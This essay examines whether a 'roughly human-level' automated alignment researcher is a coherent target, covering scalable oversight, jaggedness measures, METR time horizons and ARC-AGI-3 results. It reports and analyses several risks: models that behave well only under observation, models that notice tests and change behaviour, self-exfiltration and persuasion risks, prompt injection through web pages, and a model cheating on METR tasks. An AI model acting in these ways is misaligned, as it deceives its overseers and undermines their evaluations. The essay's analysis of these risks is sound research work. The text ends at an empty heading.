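# Whether a roughly human-level AI alignment researcher is a well-defined stage

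## The plan to build a human-level AI alignment researcher

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody can check what it does. An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that works on this problem with little or no human help. Since 2022, researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and, later, Anthropic have proposed building one that is about as good as a human expert, then using it to help align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls the gradual automation of alignment research "a leading proposal" for aligning such systems, but warns that it could produce compelling but catastrophically wrong safety assessments.

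Much of the plan's appeal is that a "human-level" system sounds capable enough to do alignment research and limited enough for people to oversee. But the plan's backers have set several different thresholds for "human-level", and AI systems' skills are less even than the term suggests.

### Where human supervision runs out

Developers of chat models rely on people to judge the models' work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mark which of several answers from a model they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. This has worked well on ordinary requests. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that people preferred InstructGPT, which OpenAI tuned with about 20,000 hours of human feedback, to an untuned model a hundred times its size.

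The method assumes that the people giving feedback can tell good work from bad. Almost anyone can do this for the politeness of an email, but few people could find every bug in a large codebase. Jan Leike, a machine learning researcher who became OpenAI's head of alignment in 2021, explained the consequence in a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The developer wants a model to learn "don't write bugs", but if raters miss some bugs, their feedback fits "don't write bugs that humans find" just as well. As models improve, their work gets harder to check, but the raters don't get better at checking it.

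Leike's larger worry was a system that does what people intend only while they are watching. Under observation it would behave just like a well-aligned one, so people could not tell the two apart by collecting more ratings of observed behaviour. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of Daniel Filan's AI risk research podcast AXRP, Leike also said that if AI does as much alignment research as millions of people would, nobody can read it all and give detailed feedback.

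OpenAI's main response was scalable oversight, a family of methods that use AI to help people evaluate work they could not evaluate well alone. In the simplest version, one model writes a program, a critic model points out a suspected bug, and a person checks that spot, which is much easier than searching the whole program. When OpenAI tried this on written summaries, people with AI critiques found 50% more flaws on average. Other versions have two AI systems debate a question before a human judge, or break an evaluation into pieces small enough for a person or a weaker model to handle. Developers can also apply the methods in stages, with people and an assistant supervising a new system on a harder task, and that system then assisting with a still harder one. All of these methods depend on the claim that judging alignment research is easier than producing it.

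Leike proposed a way to measure whether such help works, even where no expert knows the right answer. Researchers plant a flaw in a piece of work and count how often people with AI assistance find it. They can also train a copy of the model to sort flawed work from sound work, and compare its accuracy with how often the model's critiques mention the flaw. Leike calls the difference the discriminator-critique gap. A large gap means that the model has information about flaws that its critiques leave out. Filan worried that training might produce critiques that merely sound right to people, and a sorting model that has learned what looks like a problem to people. The two could then agree while both were wrong. Leike agreed that the concern was important and wanted to test how large the effect was.

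No one yet knows how far these methods can extend human judgment. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of ordinary online crowdworkers could evaluate new work in string theory, even if the task were split into parts and AI systems debated it for them. He suggests that human string theorists might be just as helpless with superhuman string theory, but he thinks work at the level of top human experts would be substantially easier to judge. More recent evidence is mixed at best. Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his colleagues had spent a good part of 2025 aiming their scalable oversight research at hard fuzzy tasks, whose results depend on judgments that experts may dispute, and had not made much progress.

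### Bootstrapping

Leike told Wiblin that he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than people, that he thought nobody else did either, and that perhaps no one alive could work it out. He proposed starting with an easier problem. If the best current model is GPT-N, developers need to align only its successor, GPT-N+1. If human researchers can do that, a virtual researcher as smart as they are should be able to do it too, faster and in many copies. Once aligned, GPT-N+1 helps align the model after it, and so on up to superintelligence. Repeating this step is called bootstrapping. In every round, Leike said, developers need to be confident that the new model is aligned enough for alignment research before they use it for that work.

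Carlsmith argues for starting this way by comparing two routes to an aligned superintelligence. People could design it unaided, or they could first build an AI that safely does alignment research as well as top experts and then continue with its help. He argues that building the research AI is no harder than building the aligned superintelligence, so if people could succeed unaided, they could also succeed with assistance. Assistance might also let them succeed where unaided work would fail.

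That seems right, but "no harder" is a weak claim, and the plan needs the research AI to be much easier to align. Carlsmith believes that it is, and grants that others may dispute this. OpenAI conceded in 2022 that it might not be. The least capable models that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned, in which case AI would contribute little to the solution. Filan raised the same concern with Leike a year later. An automated alignment researcher has to be smart, creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about how AI systems go wrong. Filan suggested that anyone who can align such a system may have no problems left for it to solve. Leike replied that superintelligence brings further problems. It would run faster and at far greater scale, developers would have to align it on every kind of task and not only on research, and they would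 want much stronger assurance than tests can give, perhaps some form of mathematical proof.

This is why the plan's backers aim at human level rather than at the most capable system they can get. The AI has to be good enough to replace expert labour, which sets a minimum, but limited enough that people can judge whether to trust it, which sets a maximum. In the interview, Wiblin summed up the hope that a system near human level would have fewer ways to trick its supervisors and that its reasoning might be easier to follow, and Leike agreed.

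No company claims to have finished this work. *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (Singh, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, as writing in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

### One target, several bars

The idea began modestly in 2022, when Leike proposed a minimal viable product, or MVP, for alignment, borrowing the business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. His alignment MVP was an AI system aligned and able enough to speed up the alignment of more capable systems. He argued that it did not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because machines work faster than people and can try many ideas in parallel, and because a person can often recognise a good idea without being able to come up with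 it. The definition requires only that the system speed up research, so it need not even match those experts.

In an August 2022 statement that Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, OpenAI described its goal in two different ways. It first said it was aiming for a system that could make "faster and better alignment research progress than humans can". Some paragraphs later, it said it needed "narrower" systems with human-level capabilities in the relevant domains, which would do as well as humans on alignment research. A system that only matched human researchers would meet the second description but not the first.

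OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its efforts and align superintelligence step by step. To align the researcher, the team would develop a training method based on scalable oversight, search the resulting model for problematic behaviour and internal workings, and test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its methods caught them. OpenAI gave itself four years and committed 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the company disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had left, and that the team never received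 the promised computing power, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work.

The announcement did not specify which humans "human-level" referred to, or on which tasks. Leike described the standard in two ways that summer. He told Wiblin that the system would be "roughly as smart as the smartest humans who are doing alignment research", which compares it with a handful of people. He spoke to Filan of automating 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research, so that output would grow ten, a hundred or a thousand times. If human time is the only limit and every task takes equally long, people who keep one task in a hundred can get through a hundred times as much. But a system could meet this second standard without resembling any human researcher, because the standard is based on the share of tasks automated.

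Carlsmith adopted Leike's term in 2025 and made it much more demanding. His alignment MVP safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research "at or above the level of top human experts". He sets the bar this high so that he can claim that anyone who reaches this milestone can do at least as well as human researchers would have done alone, only much faster. If the AI were weak at even one essential task, people would still have to do that task at human speed. His version does leave room for people to supervise and evaluate the work. He also points out that human experts disagree about which existing alignment research is any good, so one has to ask "top-human-expert alignment research according to who?"

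In January 2026 Leike said the automated alignment researcher was "in sight", mainly because Anthropic's model Claude had taken over more and more of his colleagues' research work. *Alignment is not solved* sets the bar at a model "as good as us at alignment research" that the researchers also trust more than themselves to do it well. The model must therefore match the skill of one company's alignment staff and be more trustworthy than they are, and the second requirement appears in none of the earlier wordings.

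*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) uses "automated alignment researcher" in a much narrower sense, for agents that work on one known failure at a time and try to improve scores on public safety benchmarks. OpenAI now has a broader target, an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

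A system could write and run experiments better and faster than any engineer on an alignment team, yet mostly suggest experiments not worth running. If people kept choosing the experiments, the system would speed up research and count as an alignment MVP in Leike's 2022 sense, but it would fail Carlsmith's test outright. Whether it is "roughly human-level" or "as good as us" depends on how much weight running experiments gets relative to choosing them, which neither phrase specifies.

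### Filan's question

Leike told Filan that he expected AI systems to be vastly better than people at some things and significantly worse at others, so researchers would hand over tasks one kind at a time. Filan later said that hardly anything in AI is exactly human-level. The chat models of 2023 could recall more facts than any person but were worse at arithmetic than a person with pen and paper. He asked how important the "human-level" qualifier was, and whether it would be a problem for the plan or "just so much the better" if a system far surpassed people at some of the tasks on the list.

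Leike treated this as a question about danger, which he said depends on how well the system can tell coherent lies, break through security to copy itself elsewhere, or persuade an engineer to copy it. He did not find it especially frightening for a system to know a great many facts. He proposed measuring the dangerous abilities separately and comparing them with how much the system helps with alignment research. When Filan suggested that the useful and dangerous abilities might be the same, Leike called it an empirical question, because it is very hard to know in which order skills will appear as models grow.

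If that answer is right, the safety of the plan depends on the order in which particular skills arrive, which the term "human-level" doesn't specify. If a system passes human experts at one skill after another over several years, is it at any point a human-level alignment researcher?

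## What "human-level" can mean for an AI researcher

Whether an AI researcher counts as "human-level" depends on which people it is compared with, what tools each side may use, how much time and money the system may spend, and how often it must succeed. Research takes many skills, so the answer also depends on how the comparisons are combined into one verdict. Two people who make these choices differently could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the system is human-level.

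### Which people, and on what terms

Median human performance is a common standard for AI, but most adults cannot do alignment research, so a system could outdo the average adult at every part of the job and still be useless to a laboratory. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" for one that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. Presumably every working alignment researcher falls between those two levels.

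A team is harder to match than any one of its members, because the members cover for each other's weaknesses. If one researcher designs the best experiments and another is quickest to spot statistical errors, a system that replaces the team has to match each of them at their speciality. Leike's phrase "as good as us" could refer to either the whole team or a typical member.

A rule of "at least average at everything" would exclude most people. If ten skills were unrelated, fewer than one person in a thousand would be above the median in all ten. The real share is higher because skills tend to go together. Laboratories don't hire by this rule, and will take a brilliant theorist who writes poor code because somebody else can write the code.

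Whether a system counts as human-level also depends on its tools and cost. A model that can search the web and run programs will pass tests it would fail without those tools, as will a person. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, included a cost limit in the name. A system that matched an expert but cost a thousand times her salary to run would be human-level on a benchmark but of little use for multiplying the amount of alignment research.

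### A measure of jaggedness

Researchers call an AI system jagged when its skills are uneven where human skills are even. Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to quantify this in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026).

Their method starts with a list of skills. The list can consist of cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding, or the jobs for which people actually use AI. For each skill, the evaluator picks a human comparison group, either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts, and finds its average score μ and its standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread around that average. If the model scores x, its standardised score is

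z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 0 means the model equals the human average, and a z of 2 means it is two standard deviations above. Some models are so far beyond people at certain tasks that one enormous score would swamp the rest, so the method clips z at a fixed limit, for instance 3 in either direction. The list of clipped scores is the jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of those scores:

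J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here N is the number of skills and z̄ is the mean of the clipped scores. Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Gemini models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual reasoning (z) | Mean | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
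| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two skills, jaggedness (J) is half the distance between their scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean is above zero, so on average it beats the human comparison groups, although about five people in six would do better on the visual puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro improved more on the puzzles than on the mathematics, so its mean went up while its jaggedness went down.

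Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method and leave the measurement of real models to future work. The scores also depend heavily on which people the models are compared with, and the example uses experts for mathematics but the general public for visual reasoning. If it used ordinary adults for mathematics too, Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score would probably reach the limit of 3, raising its J from 1.50 to about 2.0.

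A low J doesn't mean that a system is near human level. J is zero for any system that is equally far above people at every skill, or equally far below them. Clipping would also give a J of zero to a model four standard deviations above people at one skill and forty above them at another, because both scores would be cut to 3. A falling J could therefore mean that a model's skills are evening out or only that more of them have reached the limit. Tests with a maximum score distort J upward. With the example's figures, perfect marks on both tests would give z-scores of about 2.50 and 1.57, and so a J of 0.47, even though the model couldn't score higher on either test.

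### Average, floor, peak and output

J measures how uneven a system is, but it doesn't determine whether an uneven system counts as human-level. An invented example shows how much the possible readings of "human-level" can differ. Suppose a research project has four steps that each take a human expert the same amount of time. A system's score on a step is its speed at completing that step to an acceptable standard, with the human expert's speed set to 1. System A scores 1 on every step, and System B scores 4, 4, 0.25 and 0.25.

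| Reading of the four scores | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1 | 2.13 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 1 |
| Peak (best skill) | 1 | 4 |
| Floor (weakest skill) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Projects finished, doing the steps in turn | 1 | 0.47 |

The two systems have the same geometric mean (the fourth root of the product of the four scores), but their output is very different. System B saves time on two steps but takes four times as long as the expert on the other two, so it needs more than twice as long to finish a project. If the four steps ran in parallel, like stations on an assembly line, the two slow steps would limit the pace and B would produce a quarter as much as A.

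If a human expert takes over B's two weak steps, however, the pair finishes projects 1.6 times as fast as the expert would alone. System B therefore meets Leike's 2022 definition of an alignment MVP, which is based on output, but not Carlsmith's, which is based on the system's weakest skills. Leike's 99% standard is a third interpretation, in which it doesn't matter how far a skill exceeds the required level.

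The example favors System B by treating every weakness as slowness, which extra computing power can make up for. Extra power may not help a system that chooses bad questions, because the system could use that power to choose more bad questions.

### How definitions of general AI combine skills

People who define AGI have had to choose among the same readings of "human-level". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises "Levels of AGI", a 2024 scheme from a group that Morris also led. In that scheme, a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" system at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. Because an Expert system only has to reach its percentile on most tasks, it could still be hopeless at the few tasks on which a research project depends.

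Morris and colleagues (2026) describe these levels as a floor with spikes rising above it, and say that "human-level" need not mean "human-like". The height of the floor depends on which skills are counted. A system that cannot recognise a tune has a very low floor if music is counted, but a normal one if only the skills alignment researchers use in their work are counted.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for AGI at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind most major intelligence tests. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its 2025 successor GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

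Only a score of 100% counts as AGI, and each of the ten abilities contributes at most 10%, so a system must reach the standard in all of them. Below 100%, the total can be misleading, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) combines the same ten scores in stricter ways. GPT-5 gets 58% by the ordinary average (Fourati's rounding differs slightly), 16% by the geometric mean and 0% by the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. He argues that strength in one ability cannot make up for the absence of another, and averages across the whole range of methods to get 24%.

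The 16% depends heavily on how Fourati handles a zero score. A single zero makes any geometric mean zero, so he replaces it with one millionth. If he had used 1%, the same formula would have given about 39%. He also tries raising the memory score from zero to 30% and leaving the other scores unchanged. That adds 3 points to the ordinary average, but by the same formula it lifts the geometric mean to about 54%. When a rule is this sensitive to one weak skill, it makes more sense to look at that skill directly and ask whether the job requires it.

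In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, test a system on tasks its developers have not seen, and produce a "cognitive profile" of its strengths and weaknesses. This profile is more informative than a single total score, but someone still has to decide which weaknesses matter for research.

General intelligence may also be the wrong standard for an alignment researcher. Hendrycks and colleagues give hearing the same weight as reasoning, which is defensible when describing the human mind but odd when testing an alignment researcher. They list "Recursive AI", which could do all of AI research and development without people, as a separate milestone from AGI, and say that strategically important kinds of AI may arrive before or after AGI.

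### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, avoids combining separate skills by measuring everything in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, timed by how long a human expert needs for it, at which an AI agent should succeed at a stated rate. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It runs AI agents on the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results:

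probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and h is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). None of these figures measures how long the AI works, which is usually much less time than a person would need.

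A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which compiles values from METR's data file, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. On the curve these figures imply, the model would complete an eight-hour task about 56% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a much shorter 50% horizon, about 6.4 hours, but a longer 80% horizon, about 90 minutes. Which model looks closer to a human expert therefore depends on the success rate chosen, although the error ranges overlap so widely that the reversal may be noise.

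In a January note, one of the researchers who developed METR's time-horizon measure warned that a task whose results are hard to check may not be worth automating below 98% reliability (METR, 2026). METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. The researcher estimates that measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves.

The 50% success rate that defines a horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Those tasks were all in one field, and the differences across fields are greater. The January note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend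 on vision, partly because models perceive images poorly.

The human side of the comparison is also narrower than "expert" suggests. METR's professionals have about five years of experience on average, but they start each task without prior context, like new hires. According to the January note, top engineers such as the staff of AI companies would be faster, and those are the people an automated alignment researcher has to replace. Using them as the baseline would shorten the human time for each task, and therefore the horizon. The tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, so they provide little evidence of whether a model can choose a worthwhile question.

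Written reasoning also makes a large difference. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The paper gave a rough estimate of a 50% horizon of 8 minutes to an hour on a separate set of tasks. A person would also struggle to do research without notes, but most comparisons would not impose that condition on either the person or the model.

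By 2026, the best models had begun to exceed what METR's tests could measure. In its January update, METR (2026) doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more to 31, but it had timed people on only five of those and had to estimate the rest. In a March reanalysis, METR (2026) found that these estimates were often far off, with 80% falling within a factor of four of the true length. It also calculated that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon would drop from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes if only METR's private tasks were used. METR attributed the drop mainly to a few public tasks on which the model's very high scores seemed legitimate.

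The 50% horizon, the headline number, can fall even when a model's results improve. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the fitted curve became steeper. As a result, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled.

For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR could estimate only that the time horizon was at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that its horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these estimates reliable.

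The January note puts more weight on the long-run trend across models than on any single model's figure. That seems right, because the measure is good evidence that models can do longer and longer technical tasks but weak evidence about whether a particular model has reached the level of a particular kind of researcher.

### Whether "human-level" is the right threshold

Some researchers prefer to drop the human comparison for most purposes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that there is "no clear finish line" for AGI because abilities will not arrive together. It proposes that governments instead track three capabilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. A system with one of these capabilities could threaten national security and still fall short of AGI because it cannot, for example, fold clothes. This approach resembles Leike's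 proposal to measure dangerous abilities separately.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to using human ability as the standard. They ask whether humans are truly general, and call AGI a flawed concept even in its most coherent form. If they are right, human ability is one of many possible specialised profiles, and there is no single scale on which a machine could reach human level.

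There is a strong case against using a single threshold to judge danger, because a system's risk depends on particular combinations of abilities, and how far its abilities are from human level on average is a poor guide to those combinations. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged system might be safer than an even one because it needs people to do what it can't, or more dangerous because it has great power in one area and too little common sense to use it safely. They call for experiments to find out how jaggedness relates to real risks.

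They still think a general floor matters, because a system probably needs some minimum of memory and planning before its best skills can have much effect. The same holds for usefulness in the bootstrapping plan, which asks AI to take over work that human experts do now. That makes a human comparison hard to avoid, but it can be much more specific than "human-level". It could name the research tasks, the experts, the tools and budget, and the success rate.

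A list of capabilities used in place of the phrase would still need those details. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists "fully autonomous AI research" as one item, but it covers choosing questions, writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. A system could be much better than people at some of these and worse at others.

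## Why AI skills are uneven and whether they will even out

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues. According to Morris and colleagues' summary, the researchers found that how hard a task seems to people does not predict whether AI can do it.

If this unevenness is temporary, developers could wait for AI's weak skills to catch up, and might then have something like the all-round researcher that the bootstrapping plan describes. If it has lasting causes, they need a plan that doesn't depend on such a researcher.

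### Where the unevenness comes from

Much recent training lets a model attempt a task many times and reinforces whatever earned a good score. In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes that for this to work well, the task must be easy to restart, efficient to repeat many times, and possible to score automatically. Mathematics and code meet all three conditions. Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* describes how this kind of training became a major stage of model development that year and took over computing power that companies had meant for the earlier stage, in which models learn to imitate text. As a result, models' abilities "spike" around the tasks that a program can score.

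In research, speeding up a training program fits the conditions well, because every attempt can be timed. Deciding whether an experiment deserves a month of a team's time fits them badly, because it may take months to find out whether the decision was right, and nobody learns what the rejected experiments would have shown. Karpathy had a smaller version of this problem when he tried to write the simplest possible program for training a language model. He kept asking models to simplify it further, and they couldn't. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), he guesses that training includes no reward for that sort of taste, or not a good enough one.

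Other work depends on knowledge that is hard to put into text. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Helen Toner of the Georgetown policy research centre CSET contrasts a codebase, which is already text that a user can paste into the model's input, with the job of a colleague who manages CSET's finances. Some of the university's guidance documents are out of date, so the colleague has to know whom to ask for an exception, and whether to email or phone them. A research group has plenty of knowledge like this, such as which dataset has a known fault or why the group dropped an idea two years ago. A new human member picks it up over months. In an earlier talk, *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (2025), Toner said that models can learn during training or from the material in front of them, but have no good way to learn gradually on the job. GPT-5's score of zero for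 storing long-term memories reflects the same gap.

Karpathy adds a cause that Toner leaves out: developers choose what goes into the training data. GPT-4 was much better at chess than GPT-3.5, and Karpathy attributes this to a large amount of chess data that somebody at OpenAI decided to include, rather than to the general progress some people saw in it. He now thinks that models become unusually good at a skill when it is verifiable and "labs care", and that code gets so much attention because it is commercially valuable. Research data are probably lopsided too. Published papers contain a huge number of finished results but far fewer abandoned projects, and researchers learn much of their judgment from abandoned projects.

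Toner also points to settings in which somebody is trying to make the AI fail. A stranger can plant instructions on a web page to hijack an AI agent that reads it, while a scientist who uses AI with her own students has no such opponent. The same model could therefore be a good assistant inside a laboratory but risky to send to the open web for source material. Unlike chemistry, alignment research can also have an adversary in the thing it studies. Toner notes that some models remark that they seem to be in a test and then behave differently, much as Leike feared.

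The last proposed cause is that some work, such as chemistry, is partly physical. Robots can already do some materials research, where the work consists of mixing powders or liquids and measuring the product. But Toner's husband, a chemist, builds a part in a machine shop, finds that it doesn't quite work, figures out why and builds another. Toner doubts that an AI without decades of such tinkering could advise him over a video call as well as an experienced colleague could, even though giving advice is supposedly a purely cognitive task. This cause matters least for alignment research, nearly all of which happens on computers.

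These causes would not all have the same remedy. Where an AI lacks training data or a way to score its work, developers who want the skill badly enough can collect the data or build a scoring program, so the weakness may disappear within one model generation. Knowledge that exists only in the habits of a particular organisation is harder to obtain, and an AI that learned it at Georgetown would probably have to start again elsewhere.

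### The case that the valleys will fill

Toner considers a chart in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* the clearest expression of the opposing view. The chart plots the growth of computing power and labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler. The line then continues straight up to "Automated AI Researcher/Engineer?" Giving each model a single level makes sense only if its skills are about as even as a schoolchild's or soon will be.

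One serious argument that AI skills will even out is that they may transfer from one kind of task to another. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation, Ajeya Cotra asks what would happen if developers trained AI mostly on games, code and simulations, where data are easy to get, and this taught it how to learn. It could then pick up messier work from few examples. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, replies that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks in real organisations, which limits how fast it can improve. But he says that significant transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count heavily against his view.

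Coey (2026) argues in *On Jaggedness* that evolution made human minds good at what helped our ancestors survive, and that AI has been steadily matching people at such skills, including recognising faces, producing language and reading social situations. Coey suggests that scientific reasoning and taste came from the same process, and sees no reason why they should be an exception. I see no flaw in the analogy as a reason to expect AI to match people at the remaining skills eventually, but it doesn't show whether AI will do so at about the same time for all of them.

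The argument that matters most for alignment is that AI will take over AI research and then fix its own remaining weaknesses. Toner grants that the people who believe this might be right. But fixing those weaknesses requires research skill. If the AI is bad at choosing experiments, it has to fix that first, with poor judgment about how to do so. In her May 2025 talk, Toner listed three possible bottlenecks: errors that people must check, a lack of research taste, and the need for real-world experiments. She said she was not certain that any of them would resist automation.

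Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they concede that it could be a feature of the present stage only, and that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself to overcome its relative weaknesses. The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because Toner's claim is also compatible with AI eventually surpassing people at most or all things. She objects to skipping to that endpoint, and wants more attention paid to the order in which skills arrive and the time between them. A plan to use AI researchers before superintelligence depends on that order and timing.

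### A valley that filled in six months

The best-documented recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. A model plays unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan. The foundation deliberately looked for an AI weakness, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the design as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

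The score depends on how many moves a model needs compared with a human baseline. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the formula for each level is

score = (human moves / AI moves)²

with a maximum of 1. A model that needs ten times as many moves as the baseline gets 1%, and one that needs twice as many gets 25%. People also lose points this way. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so a score of 60% does not mean that a model is 60% of the way to human level.

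The Decoder reported that the top score when ARC-AGI-3 launched was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto reports scores of 1.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on September 3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The same report gives Astra a second score of 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each new state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. With the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models on equal terms, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness,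 not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

The 99.9% therefore measures Astra together with a memory system. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown in July that such a system, by keeping the reasoning and condensing the record, could raise GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games with no change to the model. Many reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness, which credits the newer model with an improvement that came partly from the software around it.

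The higher score can still be legitimate. A human player remembers why she made her last move, so the Standard harness arguably handicaps the model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, as long as the settings and the cost are reported clearly, but rules out harnesses built for the benchmark. With a handmade harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, presumably because the harness's developers had supplied the strategy. The performance of the whole system matters to a laboratory that wants research done. The comparable figures for how much the models themselves improved between March and September are 0.37% and 62.7%.

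That very fast rise is evidence against treating any current weakness of AI as permanent. It is less clear how general the improvement was. ARC Prize credited Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning says the pattern fits training on data from the genre, although his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. Karpathy had complained in 2025 that companies routinely build training tasks similar to popular benchmarks, which gives their models narrow peaks of skill in the areas those benchmarks test.

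Even if the gain is real, ARC-AGI-3 was a good candidate for rapid progress. A program can restart its games, run them thousands of times and score every move, so they meet all of Karpathy's conditions. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. The gain supports the view that developers can improve a weak skill once they can score it, but it gives much weaker support to the view that weak skills improve by themselves as models become more capable. The gain also doesn't yet pass the test that Cotra and Narayanan agreed on, which requires transfer from games to something that isn't a game.

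### A filled valley and a human-like profile

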